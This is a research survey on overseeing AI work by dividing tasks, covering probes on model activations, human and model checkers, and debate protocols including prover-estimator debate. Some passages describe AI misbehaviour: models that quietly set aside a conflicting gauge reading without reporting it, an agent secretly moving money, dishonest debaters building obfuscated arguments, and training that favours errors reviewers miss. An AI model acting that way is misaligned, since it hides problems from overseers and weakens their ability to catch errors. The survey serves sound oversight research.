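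A signal's usefulness depends on which errors it finds as well as how many. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested several signals separately on errors that varied between samples and errors the model repeated in every sample. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small program trained to predict something from them.

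| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Disagreement predicts the first kind of error very well but is useless or misleading for the second, almost by definition. A repeated error produces no disagreement, while some correct answers produce a little, so the error looks safer than those answers.

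Disagreement between samples therefore adds little once the overseer has taken a majority vote on each leaf. The vote has already removed most of the errors that disagreement would have flagged, and the samples agreed on most of those that remain.

Reasoning makes this worse, because it makes a model's errors more consistent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switching reasoning on in a small Qwen3 model raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem would match, from 38 to 51 per cent. When that model assigned a high probability to its answer, this suggested the answer was correct with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on. An overseer who used this probability to choose which subtasks to check, but set the rule in one mode and applied it in the other, could end up checking the subtasks least likely to be wrong. To avoid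 this, the overseer needs to test the rule on subtasks with known answers, using the same settings.

### Difficulty in a model's activations

A probe can read a model's activations before the model has written anything. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict question difficulty. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty scores based on students' results in competition mathematics, and 0.81 with scores based on human results in programming contests. The correlation was only 0.58 for school word problems, where the scores were based on language models' results.

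The two kinds of score belonged to different questions, so this result may not show that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. School word problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, which would lower the correlation whether the scores came from humans or models. The scores for the word problems also came from a public leaderboard of other models, so the probes were predicting which problems are difficult for those models. The study did not measure how well the probes identify questions that the model itself will get wrong.

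A second study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), probed models for both human difficulty, based on students' results on competition problems, and the models' own success rates on the same problems. The probes still predicted human difficulty better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, since the researchers estimated the largest model's success rate from only five attempts per question.

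They then trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. On mathematics, the probes' AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, depended on how much the model reasoned.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Probe | Prediction from the question's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

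Activations predict individual errors only moderately well, and less well as the model reasons more. In the inspection example, the probe would find about four of the ten errors at low effort and two at high effort. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss at high effort, reaching 0.76. The highest score in the study, 0.91, is less impressive than it seems because it comes from a small programming model that solved only 14 per cent of its problems, and a prediction from the words of the problem alone scored 0.86.

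On the competition problems, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did at every level of effort. The correlation between human difficulty and the probe's estimate of model difficulty also fell from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort. Human difficulty is therefore easier to read from a model than model difficulty is, but less useful for finding the model's errors.

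Probes have practical drawbacks too. The overseer needs access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The probe also needs examples of errors to learn from, and if 1 per cent of leaves are wrong, collecting 100 examples means checking about 10,000 leaves. The overseer can train the probe on a different kind of question instead, but this lowers its accuracy. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, probes trained on one of two question sets and used on the other scored 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors.

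Adding a second model's activations helped identify repeated errors because the two models often made different ones. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. But much of the benefit came from using a stronger model as the checker, which is impossible when overseeing the strongest available model. For answers by a 7-billion-parameter model, a 3-billion-parameter checker raised the AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while a 70-billion-parameter checker raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter checker, the best combination did not use the original model's activations.

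### Sending uncertain subtasks to people

Xu and colleagues also tested whether confidence could be used to decide which questions people should answer. They tuned several rules on 634 questions and tested them on another 952. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer of human raters, who were not subject experts, was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best rule for choosing between the model's and the raters' answers based on confidence was right 69.3 per cent of the time, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The raters were right where the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have gained 8.9 points.

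People could sometimes have helped the model on questions that did not look hard. In one set of factual questions, people got 12 right that the model got wrong, and all 12 needed only one lookup, such as finding the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The model did better on questions that required chaining several facts. An overseer who inspected only the questions with the most steps would have missed all 12 errors.

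In a further test, the researchers took the questions on which the model was least confident. GPT-5-mini split each one into subtasks, answered them, and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 1. People had to answer the subtasks with confidence below 0.8 and could change the other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. Each question had about nine subtasks on average, and a fifth of them went to people.

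The table gives accuracy on the 122 test questions, with the three sets of deception transcripts combined. The last column comes from a slightly larger group that includes pilot questions.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | Model alone | Divided | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% | 49% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% | 0.5% |
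| Puzzles and reasoning (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% | 23% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% | 21% |
| Specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 33% |
| Deception transcripts | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Division worked best on factual questions, where each link in a chain of facts can be looked up separately and the model identified many of the links it was unsure of. But there were only 20 questions, and division beat unaided people by just two correct answers. On the stories, division scored 25 points higher than unaided people. This is weaker evidence for sharing work between people and the model than the gain suggests, because people answered hardly any of the subtasks and the result only matched the model's score on its own.

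On some of the science questions, the model gave every subtask a confidence of at least 0.9, sent none to people, and still reached a wrong final answer. A threshold of 0.8 cannot catch errors in subtasks that the model rates above it.

### Divisions that lost the question

Dividing the task failed on the deception transcripts for a different reason. In one, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. People were supposed to help decide whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none about the assistant's behaviour. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them with high confidence,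 and sent none to a person.

A score of zero out of 17 is strange for a yes-or-no question. About a third of the full set of transcripts contained no deception, so a system that always answered "no" should have got some right, unless the selection of low-confidence cases left only deceptive ones. Perhaps the combined answers were often about gardening or payments and did not include a judgment on whether the assistant was suspicious.

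The same fault appeared in less obvious forms elsewhere. For some logic puzzles, the model translated each person's statement into formal notation with a confidence of 1.00, but included no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. It left this, the hard part of the puzzle, to the final step, where no human was involved.

In these cases every subtask answer could be correct, and high confidence in each could be justified. The signals discussed here only rank existing leaves, so they cannot flag a missing one. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model, before it divides the task, what kind of judgement is required, for example by asking of each part of a conversation whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. Before choosing which of the 300 evidence leaves to inspect, an overseer of the filter report could also spend a few minutes checking that the list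 of subquestions covers whether the studies measured sick days in comparable ways.

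## Whether people and models catch errors in small subtasks

Inspecting a risky leaf helps only if the inspector notices that the answer is wrong. A worker who solves a leaf has to produce an answer, such as the number of pupils in study 14, while an inspector accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Anagrams are easier to check than to solve, but checking a claim about surgery may take as much knowledge as making it.

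A checker can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Suppose 9 of the filter report's 300 evidence leaves are wrong. A checker who accepts everything is right 97 per cent of the time but catches no errors. A checker who catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers but also rejects 5 per cent of the right ones is right only about 95 per cent of the time. The second checker is still far more useful, because it flags about 22 leaves, 7 of which are wrong. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the acceptance rate for right answers and the rejection rate for wrong ones. On this measure, a checker who accepts everything scores 50 per cent, the same as one who guesses.

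False alarms matter more as leaves get easier. If 0.3 per cent of the leaves are wrong, the same checker still flags about 16 of them, of which probably no more than one is an error. For its verdicts to be right more often than the worker's answers, this checker would have to reject fewer than 2.5 per cent of the right answers when 3 per cent of the leaves are wrong, and fewer than 0.24 per cent when 0.3 per cent are wrong. Easier leaves therefore need a better checker, so it matters whether checking becomes more reliable as leaves get easier.

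### People who see one step

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only a small part of it. The experiment used no machine learning. Owain Evans explained when introducing it that the purpose was to learn whether methods such as amplification and debate are viable.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges then saw a single step and rated how likely it was to hold, given the evidence shown. The method accepted a claim only if the judges' combined ratings supported every step.

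Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level trees, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the rule for combining the ratings after seeing the results, and other rules did much worse. One that also favoured the more sceptical judges accepted 9 of the false claims and rejected 12 of the true ones. Judges' ratings of the same step varied widely, and their average was usually above 50 per cent even when the claim was false.

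Judges could reject this many true claims even if they accepted most sound steps. The trees had 4.2 steps on average, so if judges wrongly rejected 15 per cent of sound steps, and these errors were independent, about half of the true claims would be rejected at some step.

In eight of the nine false claims that got through, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics was the reason. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing. Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations described them as "kids" and "brats", but elsewhere the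 review mentions that one is a college graduate. The check was difficult even though the judges had only a few lines to read.

Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the trees, and the results do not show that two levels work better than one. The study also did not compare easy steps with hard ones. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) varied difficulty in an online experiment where 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI. On easy decisions, explanations of the advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones explanations may have had the opposite effect. This supports dividing tasks into pieces that people can judge, although the explanations helped mainly where people could easily have found the answer themselves.

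### Deferring to the model

People can also seem to be checking a model's work when they are following a simpler strategy. In an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggested that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

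This strategy can produce a large gain in accuracy without any oversight. Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 82 per cent right. But the person accepts every mistake the model makes on the questions the person cannot answer. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the pair does no better than the model alone.

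On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants who sent none did best. That fits the explanation, but harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories. Participants had no time to read the stories, so they could rarely answer those questions on their own.

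Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Both groups got about 74 per cent right, compared with the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting GPT-4's answer every time.

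The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model, much as the judges of film reviews had failed to notice what was missing. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong also thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to help.

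Twenty minutes is slightly longer than Ought's workers had for a leaf. But these questions needed specialist knowledge, and Recchia and colleagues caution that results may differ when checking is easier. An official looking for a pupil count on one page has less reason to defer than one deciding whether a trial's statistical method was sound, whose position is much like the freelancers'.

An overseer also must decide how much to trust a model after seeing it fail. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found that people predict an AI's performance from how hard a task is for humans, even in a setting where the two were unrelated. A failure on an easy task should then surprise people and damage their trust more than a failure on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment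 with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with a difference of around three cents, about as much as the average bid fell with two additional failures. The bids measured how much people relied on the tool, and nobody had to find errors in its work. Still, an official who sees a model misread a simple table may not become much warier than if the table had been difficult.

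### Models as checkers on easy and hard problems

A second model could check the answers to small subtasks, but early results were poor. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell if short programs did what their descriptions required. Half of the programs were right, and half were wrong but good enough to pass a weak test, such as running without crashing. GPT-3.5 and two open models judged about 60 per cent of the programs correctly, and their mistakes were mostly accepting wrong programs. GPT-4 judged about 80 per cent correctly.

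How often a model solved a problem was largely unrelated to how well it judged programs for that problem. In one example, a program had to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The program only counted the brackets of each kind, so it would accept a closing bracket that came first. GPT-3.5 approved the program, although it accounted for the order of the brackets when asked to write the program itself.

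These models are long out of date. The design may also have understated the benefit of easy problems, because each problem contributed equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs. A model that nearly always solves a problem makes few mistakes on it, and those few may be unusually hard to spot.

In a later study, *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind the Nature study, had 15 models check each other's answers to more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured difficulty by how often the models solved each question. As questions got easier, checkers accepted a larger share of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught did not clearly rise or fall.

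The checkers' written reasoning suggests that they rejected more right answers on hard problems because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. Such a mistake appeared in 39 per cent of the cases in which a checker rejected a right answer to a hard problem. Easier subtasks should therefore produce fewer false alarms, but a wrong answer to an easy subtask may be as likely to get through as a wrong answer to a hard one. Longer reasoning changed the results for wrong answers, so the lack of a trend with difficulty may not hold for the best current models.

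When models check their own answers, they can accept a larger share of their wrong answers on easy problems than on hard ones. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports results on three mathematics tests for models built on Llama 3.1. The smaller model rejected all 29 of its wrong answers on the hardest test, 22 of 29 on the middle one and 135 of 205 on the easiest. It also rejected its only right answer on the hardest test, so it was probably more likely to reject any answer to a hard problem, right or wrong, and no better at finding errors in them. The larger model accepted nearly all its answers, and rejected only 15 of its 115 wrong answers on the easiest test.

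*Variation in Verification* found that whether a wrong answer was caught depended more on the strength of the worker than on the difficulty of the question. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Some of the strong models' answers that were marked wrong may also have been right, because the answer key was mistaken. For code, Gu and colleagues had found that programs from weak and strong models were about equally hard to judge.

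Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found that models were generally more accurate checkers on tasks they were good at solving. Part of this is automatic, because a checker who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the worker. They therefore also calculated the gain from checking:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

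In the filter example, the checker who catches 80 per cent of errors raises the share of right answers from 97 to 99.4 per cent, a gain of 2.4 points. A checker who accepts every answer produces no gain. By this measure, models gained little from checking their own answers on any of the tasks. They gained more when a model from a different family checked their answers, especially in mathematics and logic. Strong models were more likely than weak ones to accept wrong answers from models in their own family.

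### Checking a proof step by step

These studies all asked for a verdict on a whole answer, whereas *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge individual steps. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from those solutions. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification.

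GPT-5 was the best of 29 checkers, with a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent. Weaker models marked almost every step as correct. The published averages imply the following rates for four of the models.

| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions grade their own steps. The models nearly always graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the researchers took as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model that accepted all its own steps would have graded the same share correctly as it had written correctly, so a model needs little skill at checking to exceed that share.

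A majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements barely improved a small model's results, presumably because the judgements shared most of their mistakes. Letting the model reason for longer improved its results a lot.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the first error in a solution more reliably when they had to label every step than when they only had to name the first wrong one. Several weaker models did worse when they had to label every step.

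Strict grading can cancel this benefit. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models grade olympiad proofs with three prompts. When the prompt demanded strict step-by-step grading, the models caught nearly all flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27 points. The researchers suspect that the models mistook local gaps for errors when other parts of the proof filled them. A worker who sees only one subtask would have even less chance of finding what fills a gap.

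Averaged over the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 88 per cent and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B 77 per cent. The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty argument and sometimes filled in a missing one without saying so. Naik and colleagues made use of the second habit with a prompt that told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Twelve such specialised prompts together exposed nearly all of 140 known errors, while the strictest single prompt exposed 108. Many of these prompts also made the model reject too many sound proofs, so the researchers combined 12 checks, some general and some specialised, and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 76 to 85 per cent. Asking different questions about the same step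 seems to work better than repeating one question.

In a small test on material easier than olympiad proofs, *Grading the Graders* (2026) found that a good model did worse when problems were divided and the parts checked. When it answered directly, the model solved all 20 symbolic mathematics problems in each of three runs. A system that divided each problem, solved the parts, checked them with a program and combined the results solved 16, 15 and 13. Most of the variation came from how the model divided the problems. In one case, a check on the final answer caught an altered result that the checks on individual steps could not have caught.

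A checker can also notice a problem and fail to report it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models pairs of problems, one consistent and one with a flaw that made it impossible. In some of the flawed cases, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 set aside a gauge reading and gave numerical answers to the remaining problem. A worker on the filter report who quietly ignored one of two conflicting pupil counts would hide the conflict from the official, who needs to know about it.

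### When the pieces are still hard to judge

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider work that, unlike Olympiad proofs and programs, often has no right answer. They examine a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research would end in an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

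They argue that dividing this work leaves some subtasks that require judgement. One would be deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new system. Experts may disagree about that, and there may be no page to check the answer against. The filter report has milder cases, such as deciding whether a trial in Norwegian schools is relevant to a city with dirtier air.

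They also argue that training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose a worker makes two kinds of mistake, each on 1 per cent of leaves, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of one kind and 20 per cent of the other, or 55 per cent overall. If training reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the rates fall to 0.1 and 0.8 per cent. The worker now makes less than half as many mistakes, but reviewers catch only 28 per cent of them, so an overseer who still assumed 55 per cent would be overconfident in the reviewers. The result would be worse if the mistakes that reviewers miss also earned better ratings, as in the earlier example of tables with two header rows.

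Their remaining worry is about combining results. If ten studies each had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that a system is safe, and their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million times. But if all ten relied on an assumption that had a 5 per cent chance of being false, and were all wrong when it was, the chance that all ten are wrong would be at least 5 per cent. Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal how much they depend on each other, and each could be correct on its own terms. Debate and similar methods mostly avoid this problem by treating an argument as a chain of deductions, which leaves out weighing uncertain evidence.

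Bowkis and colleagues concede that division is still useful if people can judge each subtask more reliably than the whole task, but they say how often this holds in safety research is an open question. As with solving, greater reliability on each subtask is not enough if every subtask has to be judged correctly. Someone who judges the whole task correctly 70 per cent of the time, and each of five subtasks correctly 90 per cent of the time, judges all five correctly only 59 per cent of the time if the errors are independent.

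### Better than unaided review

Much of this pessimism depends on the standard that oversight has to meet. A more common problem may be that a model takes too many actions for people to check them all, even though a person could judge any one of them given enough time. Discussions of oversight often focus instead on actions too subtle for anyone to ever understand. When the problem is the number of actions, oversight can be imperfect as long as it catches more errors than unaided review with the same effort, or as many with less.

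A mediocre checker can easily meet that standard. If the official needs eight minutes to decide whether an evidence leaf is right, checking all 300 would take 40 hours. Checking only the 22 leaves flagged by the checker who catches 80 per cent of errors would take three hours and find about seven of the nine errors, while three hours of random checks would find less than one on average. The checker's 15 false alarms take up two of the three hours and do no other harm.

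Developers can also choose how much to spend on judging each action. If more capable models can learn from fewer examples, developers could collect fewer human judgements and spend much more on each one. The first AI systems that pose serious risks may also not be much more capable than people, in which case few of their actions would be beyond human understanding however much developers spent.

This argument works where more time leads to a better verdict. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers were no more accurate after 20 minutes of research than they would have been if they had simply trusted the model, and the research made them more confident in wrong answers. The argument also works best where the number of undetected errors matters more than any single error. A city that buys air filters because of a report with two misread tables can check the sick-day figures a year later and change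 course. There may be no such chance with the safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because a single overconfident estimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

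## Debate when the judge errs on easy questions

A debate follows one path to a single leaf, so the judge of the filter report never sees the other 299 evidence leaves and cannot misjudge them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is good evidence of who is better, although it follows only one line through the tree of possible moves. Similarly, if both debaters argue well, the result on one path indicates who would have won had the judge checked the whole tree.

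Debate seems to tolerate judge errors because the judge rules on only one leaf. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 leaves, all true and all necessary, and the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true leaves. If the judge ruled on every leaf and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection would be 63 per cent. In a debate, a dishonest critic who attacks a leaf at random wins only 1 per cent of the time.

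A good critic, though, chooses which leaf to attack rather than picking one at random. If the judge's mistakes are repeated errors and the critic knows which leaves trigger them, the critic wins whenever the tree contains at least one such leaf. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, which is the same risk as if the judge ruled on all 100 leaves, even though it rules on only one.

| True leaves the judge rejects | Critic cannot predict the errors | Critic knows the errors |
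|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

For debate, it matters more whether a critic can predict the judge's errors than how common they are. A judge who makes unpredictable errors on 5 per cent of leaves is safer here than one who makes predictable errors on 0.1 per cent. If the judge errs on 1 per cent of leaves, a critic who can recognise only one in ten of those errors still wins about 10 per cent of the time.

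The critic does not need to understand the judge to exploit its errors, because training rewards whatever attacks tend to mislead the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones.

The 63 per cent figure depends on how the judge's errors are spread across trees and on whether the honest defender can avoid them. If one tree in ten contained ten errors and the rest contained none, the knowledgeable critic would win only 10 per cent of debates. An honest defender who also knows which questions the judge gets wrong can choose an argument that avoids them. If the defender had three separate arguments to choose from, each with 100 leaves and independent errors, all three would contain a question the judge gets wrong only about 25 per cent of the time.

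A dishonest defender of a false claim has a similar advantage. The defender has to put a falsehood somewhere in the tree, but can look for a leaf where the judge will wrongly accept it. An honest critic may then lose even after finding the false leaf immediately, because the judge believes it is true.

### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

Debate can also fail with a perfect judge. In the earlier example of counting primes, the honest debater always picked the half of the range that contained the error, which assumes the debater knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that, in experiments with human debaters, the dishonest side could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed but in which neither could find the flaw. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

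Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test shows that it does. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and divides this into the subclaims that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One of these must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. The easy question has become two hard ones, and dividing them further repeats the problem. Each leaf is the simple claim that one particular number does not divide RSA-2048, and a judge with a calculator could get every leaf right. The debate still fails, because nearly every path ends at a true leaf.

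The honest debater can object that a flawed argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge has trouble telling the two apart because almost every step in the flawed one is right. If one step in 10,000 is false, 100 random checks will miss it 99 per cent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a mistake in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been studying, since they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them. To construct one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim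 supports the answer, and repeats the process. This produces many plausible subclaims, some of them false, and the debater need not know which.

These debates also showed that a narrow leaf can be hard to judge. In the honest argument trees, the two sides sometimes ended up disagreeing about whether a statement was almost certain or only 96 per cent likely. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

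They concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw. This can happen because the argument is small, or because it is robust enough that its conclusion could be wrong only if it had many flaws. Later protocols build on the second possibility.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues made the critic's job easier in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026). The critic, Bob, now only has to give reasonable probabilities rather than find the flaw. They first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. A debate between Bob and the prover, Alice, goes as follows.

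1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim then holds. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
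5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the bottom level, a human verdict replaces the random draw.

Bob loses points if his probabilities are inconsistent. If he gives the main claim a probability of 10 per cent and then calls all its subclaims nearly certain, the draw will usually make the claim true, and Alice can gain points for having said that 10 per cent was too low.

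Obfuscated arguments no longer help Alice. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side knows which, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with calling the main claim false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then has to pick a subclaim, and for almost any she chooses, Bob's estimate that it is 99 per cent likely to be true is only one percentage point off.

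Unfortunately, the same answer would defeat an honest Alice. If all 100 subclaims are true, 99 per cent is still only one point off for each, yet Bob's "exactly one is false" makes a true claim look false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the combined answer is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε,

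however the errors depend on each other. For a claim that needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. It is much lower for a claim that rests on a clear majority. If 40 of the filter report's 60 studies found fewer sick days, at least 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Errors that always hit a random ten of the 40 would make each study wrong a quarter of the time and overturn the majority every time, so ρ is 4.

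The guarantee has two halves. With d levels of division, an honest Alice who has a stable division and can answer all its subclaims earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average to about

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1),

plus an error allowance that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Wrong answers therefore cost Alice points. If she can find stable divisions for nearly all questions, and training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds well to whatever strategy she has settled on, she will answer nearly all questions correctly. Where only delicate arguments support a true claim, Alice loses, so a lack of stability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

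The proof does not yet give a practical training method. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each claim has to divide into only a few parts. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce one.

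The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle whose verdict on every leaf is true, so "correct" means whatever answer the human verdicts imply. Stability limits the damage from wrong verdicts, but not by much in the worst case, because errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level. With ρ at 4 and three levels, a 1 per cent error rate at the leaves could become 64 per cent at the top, but only if the errors coincided in the most damaging way. If errors on different studies were independent, the judge would almost never be wrong about ten of the 40 at once.

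### A simpler protocol with random choices

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol for the same kind of problem, with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses if her answers do not imply the claim. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers, and Alice also loses if this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and the process repeats until a human rules on a leaf. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer there.

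The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, turns out to be the same quantity as ρ in the stability condition. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more and makes the total weight as small as possible, subject to

Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion.

The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. In the example of the 60 studies, each of the 40 favourable ones has a weight of 1/10, so the total is 4.

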